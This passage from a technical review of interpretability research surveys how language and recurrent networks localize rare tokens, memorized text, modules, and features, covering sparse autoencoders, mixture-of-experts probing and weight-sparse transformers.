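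The attention results are easier to interpret, and they show no sign of a dedicated route for rare tokens. If there were one, removing the right attention head should sharply reduce the activity of the rare-token neurons. In Pythia-410M, removing the most influential head reduced it by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head and 42.1% for all the heads in a layer. Heads also distributed their attention similarly for rare and common tokens, with a correlation of 0.89. However, removing one head at a time could miss a route that has a backup.

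These studies cover only the layer closest to the output, in models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They also define "rare" differently: *Distributed Specialization* uses the 15th percentile of token frequency as its cutoff, and the other two papers use the 50th. The group has 15 to 20 neurons in one paper and about 70 in another. Most importantly, *Distributed Specialization* leaves out the very rarest tokens because results for them were inconsistent. Those tokens are the most like a hidden trigger, and we can't assume the finding applies to them.

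### The same circuit for rare and common words

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. In their task, the model sees five words, then a sixth, then ten others, and then the first five again. It then has to produce the sixth. All the words in a prompt came from one frequency band. An algorithm found each circuit by removing connections that barely affected the output. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

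The circuits for rarer words were larger, but this is weak evidence that rare words need more components, because the differences between the circuits for each frequency band came mostly from the search for circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Connections found for only one band usually helped with the other bands too, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules with different components, and there the same method found a real difference.

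This is compatible with the rare-token neurons, since the smallest components tested here were whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the test couldn't detect a group of neurons inside an MLP layer. The task also matters. Copying a word requires no knowledge about it, so one general procedure can work for both rare and common words. A similar test on subject–verb agreement, another general rule, gave the same pattern.

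### Memorized text

A network needs information about a particular passage to recite it, but the capacity argument doesn't easily explain which passages a network memorizes. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a model with 20 million parameters trained on about 65,000 passages of English text, more than it could store. The model memorized the passages with the rarest words the most, whereas it should have given them up if frequency determined what a full network keeps. Of the 20 most memorized passages, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew. This is probably because general knowledge of English helps to predict an ordinary passage even if the model hasn't memorized it, but is of little use for Japanese, so failing to memorize a Japanese passage increases the model's prediction error more.

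To find out where memorized text is in the weights, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a weight matrix with inputs $a$ and output gradients $g$, they approximated the average curvature from two matrices:

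$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then the weight direction $u_iv_j^\top$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

Averaging over many inputs gives rare memories a low score. Suppose a general skill has curvature 1 on half of all inputs, and a memorized passage has curvature 100 on one input in 100,000. The averages are 0.5 and 0.001. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and compared its performance before and after:

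| Kind of task | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Among facts, the rarer kinds suffered most. Accuracy on which person heads a company fell by 78%, while the most frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. (The ordering by frequency was approximate and came from an earlier model.)

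The method is biased towards finding rare memories in low-curvature directions, because curvature is averaged over inputs and is low for anything few inputs use. The result for logical reasoning is more informative. It survived the removal of these directions, so it doesn't depend much on them. Arithmetic got worse, although simple addition isn't rare. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may depend on narrowly used directions for precise calculation, or that the model has memorized some of the problems.

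The fall in recitation overstates how much the edit removed, and Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memories are gone. They counted a passage as recited only if the model reproduced all 48 tokens of its continuation. If each token were still correct 93% of the time, independently of the others, the model would recite only $0.93^{48}\approx3\%$ of passages, close to the 3.4% they measured on passages from the training data. For famous quotations, where the test covered eight tokens, the 16% they measured corresponds to about 80% accuracy per token.

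Memorized text is therefore partly separate from general skills, but it is not compact. Each direction can involve every neuron in a layer, and Merullo and colleagues describe memorization as "likely highly distributed". Even in one of the clearest cases of separation, memorized text activated the lower half of the directions only 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. In image models, stronger weight decay usually made the separation sharper.

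*Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes other attempts to locate memorized text, which produced conflicting results. One study found a single attention head in the lower layers that was strongly associated with memorization. Another reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. A third found that certain tokens in the prompt trigger parts of the continuation, and the model's general language ability fills in the rest. If so, a memorized paragraph depends on many triggers, and no single component stores it unless training forces it into one.

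### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can show that a concept has its own direction, but they don't settle the question, because the concepts they find depend on the autoencoder's size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that whether an autoencoder has a direction for a concept depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training data, and that larger autoencoders have directions for rarer concepts. The study estimates that an autoencoder would need about a billion active directions to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

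However, an autoencoder also has limited capacity, and its training loss can favor dropping rare features, as in the toy models. Its training data was very similar to the model's, so the study couldn't tell which dataset mattered. A rare concept may have a clear direction in the model that the autoencoder never learned.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found a different relation with frequency. They searched 3.9 million autoencoder directions in six models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants. About two thirds belonged to words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, 2.5 times the share in the comparison group, so both very common and very rare words were underrepresented. A model can also have a direction for a word without depending on it much. Removing the direction for a function word such as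 "the" lowered the model's score for that word by 0.22 on average, while removing one for an ordinary noun lowered it by only 0.06.

The choice of autoencoder had a large effect. After Cho and colleagues removed a word's direction, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank in 96% to 98% of cases with one family of autoencoders. With other families trained on the same model, the removal did lasting damage. It is therefore hard to infer a single relation between frequency and localization from autoencoders.

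### Why frequency alone predicts poorly

Neither prediction fits all of these results:

| Study | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Limited capacity, for whether a network learns a rare task |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Shared neurons for word pairs, separate neurons for contexts |
| Liu and colleagues | Extra influential neurons for rare tokens as a class, not one for each token |
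| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Neither, since rare and common words use the same connections |
| Merullo and colleagues | Separation from general skills, but across many neurons |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Limited capacity, possibly the autoencoder's |
| Cho and colleagues | Neither, since words of middling frequency most often have their own direction |

As in the toy models, rarity reduces the loss from dropping a feature, but it also reduces the loss from storing it in shared dimensions. A large loss on each failure can outweigh rarity, as with the Japanese passages. It also matters whether a general rule already covers the rare case. A model can copy a rare word with the same connections it uses for a common one, but it has to store the name of a company's chief executive. Two equally rare functions can therefore end up in very different parts of the network.

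## When do networks form separate modules for separate tasks?

In the five-rule networks, a weight penalty separated functions that otherwise overlapped. The tasks themselves might also lead a network to form *modules*, groups of components that interact mostly with one another and serve one function or task. This definition covers both wiring and function, but many studies measure only one.

### Clusters in the weights

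An early search for modules in ordinary trained networks looked only at the wiring. It began with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended and replaced. As with graph modularity, they divided the neurons into groups by the strength of the links between them, but they scored a division into $k$ groups by its normalized cut:

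$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' link strengths. Each term is therefore the share of a group's link strength that leads out of it, and dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share. A lower average means a more clustered network.

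Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters by chance. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. The table converts their results for $k=12$ into average shares. The original networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits.

| Network | Link strength leaving its group | After shuffling |
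|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85–87% | not measured |
| Trained | 84% | 85% |
| Trained, then pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Trained with dropout, then pruned | 70% | 77% |

Pruning removed 90% of the weights. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so the 2020 paper predicted that it would make each neuron rely on many others and weaken the clusters. Dropout strengthened them instead, and neither paper established why.

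In all three trained conditions, every network was more clustered than all 50 of its shuffled versions, but the differences are small. Even in the most clustered networks, 70% of the link strength runs between groups, and the 2020 paper calls its networks "still rather monolithic". The result also depends on the type of network. After pruning, small convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image, were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Several large image classifiers were more clustered than theirs, but for one of them, ResNet-50, the share of link strength between groups was 34.4%, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled versions.

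The clusters seem to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clustered than chance. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether the structure of a task matters. They put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, which a network could compute by processing each half separately. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the gap between the trained and shuffled networks was 6 percentage points for the sum and 1 point for the control. When pictures of clothing replaced the digits, however, the gaps were almost equal,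 at 3.4 and 2.9 points. Training on a dataset of both digit images and vertical-line images did not produce more clusters than training on the lines alone.

Later work found that clusters in the weights do not reliably indicate function. Béna and Goodman's two-part networks could have clusters without functional specialization, and specialization can also occur without clusters. *Growing Brains* describes an example in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. The neurons form groups with similar activity, but the weights have no matching groups.

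### When mixing two variables saves energy

A theory based on neurons' activity makes more precise predictions. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when each neuron should encode a single variable and when it should mix several. In their model, neurons $z$ store a list of variables $s$, and a linear readout must recover them exactly:

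$$z=W_{\text{in}}s+b_{\text{in}},\qquad s=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}},\qquad z\ge 0.$$

There are more neurons than variables, so a shortage of neurons can't cause them to mix variables. The theory concerns the solution that uses the least energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. The weight penalty is the same for separate neurons and a rotated arrangement, so the activity term determines whether neurons mix variables.

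Take a mixed neuron, $z=w_1s_1+w_2s_2+b$, where both variables have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Its activity can't be negative, so the bias $b$ has to cancel the lowest value that the weighted sum ever takes. Any larger bias would waste energy, and therefore

$$b=-\min\,(w_1s_1+w_2s_2).$$

The neuron's average squared activity is $w_1^2\langle s_1^2\rangle+w_2^2\langle s_2^2\rangle+b^2$, where the angle brackets mean an average over the data. Now split it into two neurons, one for each variable, with the same weights. The first two terms stay the same, but each neuron needs a bias of its own, $b_1=-\min(w_1s_1)$ and $b_2=-\min(w_2s_2)$. Mixing saves energy only if

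$$b^2<b_1^2+b_2^2 .$$

Suppose both weights are positive. If the two variables ever take their lowest values on the same input, then $b=b_1+b_2$. The square of this sum is larger than $b_1^2+b_2^2$, so encoding the variables in separate neurons uses less energy than mixing them.

For example, suppose the data contain five combinations of $s_1$ and $s_2$:

| $s_1, s_2$ | Share of inputs | Mixed neuron, $s_1+s_2+1$ | Separate neurons, $s_1+1$ and $s_2+1$ |
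|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2/8 | 3 | 2, 2 |
| 1, −1 | 1/8 | 1 | 2, 0 |
| −1, 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| −1, 0 | 2/8 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, −1 | 2/8 | 0 | 1, 0 |

The corner where both variables equal −1 is missing, so a bias of 1 is enough for the mixed neuron. Its average squared activity is 2.5, compared with a total of 3.5 for the two separate neurons. Adding a single input with $s_1=s_2=-1$ to a million others hardly changes the averages, but the mixed neuron then needs a bias of 2. This raises its average squared activity to 5.5, which is more than the total for separate neurons.

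One mixed neuron can't recover both variables, so a full solution needs other neurons as well. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best solution keeps every neuron to a single variable exactly when no mixture of variables would save energy. With each variable measured from its mean, and its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest, the condition is

$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot s^{[i]}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\langle s_js_k\rangle>\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2$$

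for every set of weights $w$ that mixes variables, where $i$ runs over the inputs. For uncorrelated variables, this has a simple geometric meaning. Plot every input as a point and draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The neurons separate if this shape encloses an ellipse whose half-widths are the distances from the mean to each variable's lowest value. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. With all four corners present, the shape is a square that contains the circle, while without the fourth corner one edge cuts through it. Trimming the corner slightly does no harm, as long as $s_1+s_2$ still falls to about −1.41.

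Statistical dependence between variables affects whether they separate much less than their range does. Suppose both variables are always 1 or −1 and agree on 99% of inputs, giving a correlation of 0.98. All four combinations of values still occur. The most efficient mixed neuron with equal-sized weights encodes the difference $s_1-s_2$ and uses 4.04 units of energy, compared with 4 for two separate neurons, so separation is still slightly more efficient. Dorrell and colleagues generated many datasets and found the best representation for each. Their condition correctly predicted which ones would separate the variables, but a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

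### Tests of the range condition

The proof covers linear networks, but the same pattern appeared when Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear ones. In one task, a ReLU network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the data included all combinations of the two answers, each hidden neuron encoded only one answer if training penalized activity and weights, but not otherwise. Removing corner combinations from the data caused a lot of mixing, with neurons encoding both answers, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners, even when the answers were equally dependent on each other in both cases. The same ordering held for a nonlinear network trained to copy its inputs and for a method that learns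 separate factors from realistic images.

Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track both its position in simulated rooms and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms, the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in the others it could be anywhere. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, position and reward became more strongly correlated, but separate neurons still encoded the two variables. Individual neurons mixed them only when every room had fixed rewards and some combinations of position and reward never occurred.

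These results could help predict which features have their own neurons in a language model, but the theory relies on assumptions that most language models don't meet. The models usually have no explicit penalty on activity, many of their internal variables can be negative, and they don't have to recover every variable exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error in exchange for lower energy, very rare data points no longer affected the representation. The one input in a million would then matter only if the loss penalized an error on it heavily enough.

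The theory also implies that neurons that seem to mix variables may each encode a single variable the experimenter hasn't considered. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would think the third object's neurons encoded both of them.

Networks don't always use separate neurons for independent tasks. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to remember two independent streams of input. The neurons mixed the streams unless training penalized information shared between two groups of neurons.

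### Goals that change during training

Repeatedly changing a network's goal may also cause it to form modules. Kashtan and Alon (2005) studied this with simulated evolution, which selects among random variations instead of following a gradient. According to Shi, Ouyang and Qian's summary, modular networks can emerge under *modularly varying goals*, where successive goals combine the same subgoals in different ways.

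For example, a goal might alternate between "there is an object on the left and on the right" and "there is an object on the left or on the right". A network with a separate detector for each side only has to change its last step when the goal switches, whereas one that mixes the two sides from the start may have to change many more connections. If the goal never changed, separate detectors would lose this advantage, and a mixed solution that worked equally well would be just as likely to survive.

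Training usually combines all the tasks in one shuffled dataset, which removes most of this pressure. Learning tasks one after another is closer to Kashtan and Alon's setting. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, compared three ways of training recurrent networks on cognitive tasks. Networks that learned several tasks had more modular wiring than networks that learned one, and those that learned the tasks in sequence had the most modular wiring. The difference between learning several tasks and one was greatest when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity to represent them.

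Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained networks of different sizes on up to 20 related tasks and measured the modularity $Q$ of their recurrent weights. $Q$ rose with the number of tasks in networks with 16 or 25 units, but did not depend on it in networks with 32 or 64. A later version of Béna and Goodman's study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), likewise found that specialization appears mostly when a network's resources are very limited, and only if the features of its environment are separable.

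The link between modular wiring and the number of tasks was strongest in Wu and Gu's smallest networks, which also performed worse, so this comparison can't show that the modules helped. The 2026 study provides better evidence. According to Shi, Ouyang and Qian, Wu and colleagues kept a network's learned pattern of connections, reset its weights, and found that the pattern could improve later learning, especially when capacity was limited.

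Networks can also become more modular when their connections are added gradually during training. Wu and Gu started some networks of 84 units with no recurrent connections and added 10 after every 500 batches of training, until they had 800. These networks became more modular than networks that had 800 recurrent connections from the start, under each of three rules for placing connections. The experiment changed both when connections formed and how many were available early in training, so it doesn't show which caused the difference.

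These results need not conflict with the toy models of storage, in which a shortage of dimensions makes features share them. $Q$ measures only how units are connected, and a tightly connected group of units can serve many tasks. Wu and Gu suggest that modules help a small network because it can reuse them.

### Modules for steps instead of tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found reuse of this kind in recurrent networks that learned many tasks. They describe the networks' computations in terms of *dynamical motifs*, recurring patterns of activity over time that each perform a step such as holding a value in memory. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* reports that a trained network could reuse its motifs on a new task that differed slightly from the old ones. Networks without relevant training had difficulty learning it, and their results varied.

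A search for one module per task will miss modules organized around a step that several tasks share. The result also depends on the kind of component examined. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks and found groups of specialized units in some networks but not in others, depending on the activation function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, re-examined this difference using 11 of these tasks. They compared two tasks that have no computational steps in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

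In networks with softplus units, whose activity is always positive, 74% of the units were specialized for one of the two tasks, compared with only 30% in networks with tanh units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1. Saha and colleagues then looked for a *double dissociation*, in which ablating one set of components impairs only the first task and ablating another set impairs only the second. They scored how well the network separated the tasks and deducted points when an ablation damaged the wrong task.

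| Components ablated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activation space | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions that need not be at right angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network therefore separates the tasks, but along directions that don't line up with single units. This claim is testable even though any direction can count as a component here, because ablating a set of directions has to damage one task and spare the other. Tanh networks still score well below softplus networks. This difference fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which non-negative activity is one of the conditions that favour single-purpose neurons, but Saha and colleagues did not test that explanation.

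They report similar subspaces (sets of directions) for the content and style of images and for the syntax and meaning of sentences. The main test for these pretrained models was whether inputs close together in a subspace share the intended property. This test, like a probe, provides weaker evidence than an ablation.

Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, find that networks trained on context-dependent behaviour develop specialized groups of neurons only when the input is low-dimensional, meaning it varies along only a few directions. They also examine when tasks separate into subspaces at right angles to one another instead of into groups of neurons.

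### When sharing is better than separation

A network needs fewer neurons when tasks share the steps they have in common. Suppose each of 20 tasks needs the same 10-neuron step, followed by a 2-neuron step of its own. Separate modules would need 240 neurons in total, while sharing the first step reduces the total to 50.

The main disadvantage of sharing is interference, which depends on whether tasks need the same components at the same time. Two digits that a network has to process together compete for the same neurons, while two tasks that never occur on the same input can use the same neurons at different times. Filan and colleagues' results with digits fit this distinction, since the sum of two digits produced extra clusters and a mixture of digit and line images did not. However, the softplus networks developed specialized units even though they performed only one task at a time.

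Similarity between tasks is probably a better guide. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 networks on five decision tasks at once. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, though the one with three options instead of two needed an extra dimension. The fifth, which required the network to remember options presented one after another, used a nearly perpendicular subspace. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* found that similar tasks also overlapped more than dissimilar ones in networks built with separate modules for different tasks, but only when training kept the representation low-dimensional. With high-dimensional representations, the built-in modules made little difference.

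Networks can form separate modules even for tasks that seem closely related, if the tasks depend on different features. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Dobs and colleagues (2022), who found that convolutional networks trained to recognize both faces and objects divided into two subnetworks, one for each. Both tasks are image classification, so one could not have predicted the split from a description of the tasks alone.

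## How does architecture change what is localized?

In Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks, whether units specialized depended on the activation function, even though the tasks were the same. Architecture can therefore change what is localized without any change in the data. A nonlinearity favours features aligned with the axes it acts on. A router or similar rule can restrict each input to a few components, and limiting the number of connections can leave each neuron exchanging information with very few others.

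### Favoured axes and the optimizer

No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so in theory a feature there should be no more likely to line up with a coordinate than with any other direction. In practice, some coordinates stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient, so all weights move equally far on the first step.

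Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent moves the first ten times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally, in the direction $(1, 1)$. Rotating the coordinates by 45° changes the gradient to $(0.64, 0.78)$. Adam again moves both coordinates equally, but in the original coordinates this step is $(1.41, 0)$, so the second weight doesn't move. Gradient descent takes the same step with or without the rotation.

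Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed that the axes affect what Adam learns in attention heads. Two copies of a transformer started out computing the same function, but one had rotated query and key weights, which determine where a head attends. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also depend on the axes, while Muon and Shampoo do not. Singh's result does not show that Adam lines features up with the axes.

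*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested the role of the axes by computing the Adam optimizer's averages in rotated coordinates. This almost eliminated the few coordinates with extremely large values, but a coordinate with large values does not necessarily carry a feature of its own.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how well the coordinates line up with anything meaningful. They matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another, then checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation chosen to give the best match did far better than either. The models' own coordinates also matched linguistic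 properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, slightly better than random ones did.

In Pythia models, this advantage grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, so most of it is learned. de Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate may take on the tuning of a few MLP neurons that supply most of its input, and that Adam may encourage this, though they did not compare optimizers. The advantage is too small to make single residual coordinates a good place to look for a function.

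### Limiting how many neurons are active

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories and set all but the most active neurons in each MLP layer to zero. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active on a token. To test whether a neuron had a single function, they asked a language model to describe the text that activated the neuron most, and then to use that description to predict which other passages would activate it.

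| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model 32 times wider raised the score by 0.10, and limiting activity at that width raised it by another 0.20, where guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss, although few of them were active at once.

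Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's activity. A dense neuron's activity was associated with about 150 sparse neurons. The two layers compute nearly the same function, so the difference in how it is distributed comes from the architecture. The figure of 20 may be too high because some of the dense activity corresponds to other sparse neurons, up to seven of which are active at the same time.

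### Experts in a toy model

A mixture of experts limits which groups of neurons are active. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added a router to the toy model that stores features in too few dimensions. Each of $E$ experts has its own weights $W^e$ and $m$ hidden dimensions. The router sends an input to the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their reconstructions:

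$$x'=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} w_e\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x+b^e\big).$$

Here $w_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$. In the dense toy model, any two features can interfere, but with a router that picks one expert, a feature can interfere only with other features that the same expert represents.

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment, varying one feature's importance and the activation sparsity of all the features. Dense networks again showed sharp boundaries between dropping the feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in shared dimensions. With more experts, the changes became gradual, and experts tended to represent features with less overlap. At intermediate levels of activation sparsity, similar settings could produce quite different arrangements. They conclude that routing sparsity, meaning how small a share of the experts is active, describes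 these networks better than feature importance or activation sparsity does.

However, the networks with more experts also had more dimensions in total. In the simplest case, the dense network had one dimension for two features, while the other network had two experts with one dimension each, so the router could give each feature its own expert. The experiment kept the number of *active* dimensions the same, which is reasonable for comparing how much compute the networks use, but it can't separate the effect of routing from that of extra capacity.

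Another experiment kept the total number of dimensions fixed at 20, with 100 equally important features. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the dimensions were divided among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. But the share of active experts stayed between 20% and 25%, so this trend concerns the number of experts, not routing sparsity. The measure may also exaggerate the trend, because it averages over the experts using router weights that add up to 1, then divides by $k$, the number of active experts, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three networks. The dense network had the lowest loss throughout, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

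A feature's importance still affected how each expert stored it. When Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each expert received particular features, the expert gave separate directions only to the most important of them. If all features were equally important, every expert stored them with overlap. The starting weights mattered too. In one example with two features and three experts, a network that sent every input to one expert had a loss of 0.08, while an identical network that used all three had a loss of 0.025.

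Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction overlaps little with those of other features, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Their router also receives the features separately, before any compression. In a language model, the router reads the residual stream, where features already overlap, so it may be less able to keep them apart.

### Probing the experts of language models

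Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language), types of code statement, and simple properties of text such as containing a digit. For each concept, they trained probes that could use 1 to 64 neurons in a dense layer or an expert, and reported the best result in each model.

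When probes used a single neuron, experts often scored close to their maximum, while dense layers scored much lower. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

Total parameter count doesn't explain why experts score higher. Herbst and colleagues compared two OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of them on each token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of them.

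A more serious problem is that Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router may already have done most of the classification. They balanced the examples with and without a concept before this filtering, and describe no rebalancing afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The same probe scores 0.67 on the balanced data for a dense layer.

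Choosing the best expert also favours the mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its score is the best of 1,024, while OLMo-7B's is the best of 32 layers. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens, or about 156 of the 1,250 test tokens. If every probe in both models were truly 90% accurate and the same test tokens decided which probe was best, luck alone would raise the top score to about 97% for OLMoE and 92% for OLMo-7B. OLMoE also has about a million expert neurons to search, three times as many as OLMo-7B has in its MLP layers.

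Both problems get worse with sparser routing, because the router filters out more tokens and the models tend to have more experts, so they could account for some of the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3. A fairer test would probe each expert on all tokens, count its neurons' activations as zero when the router doesn't select it, and choose the best expert using separate data. Without such a test, the study is better evidence that a router and a neuron together localize a concept than that expert neurons are more selective by themselves.

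### What experts specialize in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialize in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens. Herbst and colleagues think most experts perform narrower operations. For each expert, they collected the passages where it added the largest vector to the residual stream, and asked a language model to describe its role. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in an early layer completes chemical names. In Qwen3, an expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Given these descriptions, another language model could usually tell an expert's passages from those of other experts, with most F1 scores above 0.8.

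The passages used to write and check each description all came from the expert's top 40, so the descriptions cover only its strongest effects. An average expert in OLMoE processes an eighth of all tokens. LaTeX brackets make up a much smaller share of ordinary text, so an average expert that handles them must do other work too. Some descriptions were wrong even for the top passages. One expert seemed to complete abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 examples, but it also completed words such as "jungle" and "answers".

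Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts for 30 experts to test whether the experts affect predictions as described. For an expert that completes idioms, a prompt might contain "the elephant in the room", where the expert should act on "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. Since OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, this shows little more than that the router chose the right one, though in many cases the expert ranked first. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, less often than the 87.5% expected from random choice. More informatively, the router consistently chose experts for prompts that matched their descriptions. Herbst and colleagues did not switch the experts off, so it is unclear whether other experts could have replaced them.

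They also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence against broad subject specialists. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, since dividing the same tokens into finer groups generally increases the difference between two distributions. The descriptions of individual experts are better evidence for narrow operations, though they include exceptions, such as an expert that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

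### Limiting the number of connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited connections instead of activity. At every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. An L1 penalty grows with the size of the weights, whereas this rule limits only the number of nonzero weights. It corresponds to $\gamma=0$ in the formula for splitting a function among $k$ chains of $L$ weights, so the formula gives $Lk$, and fifty chains use fifty times as many connections as one.

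Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

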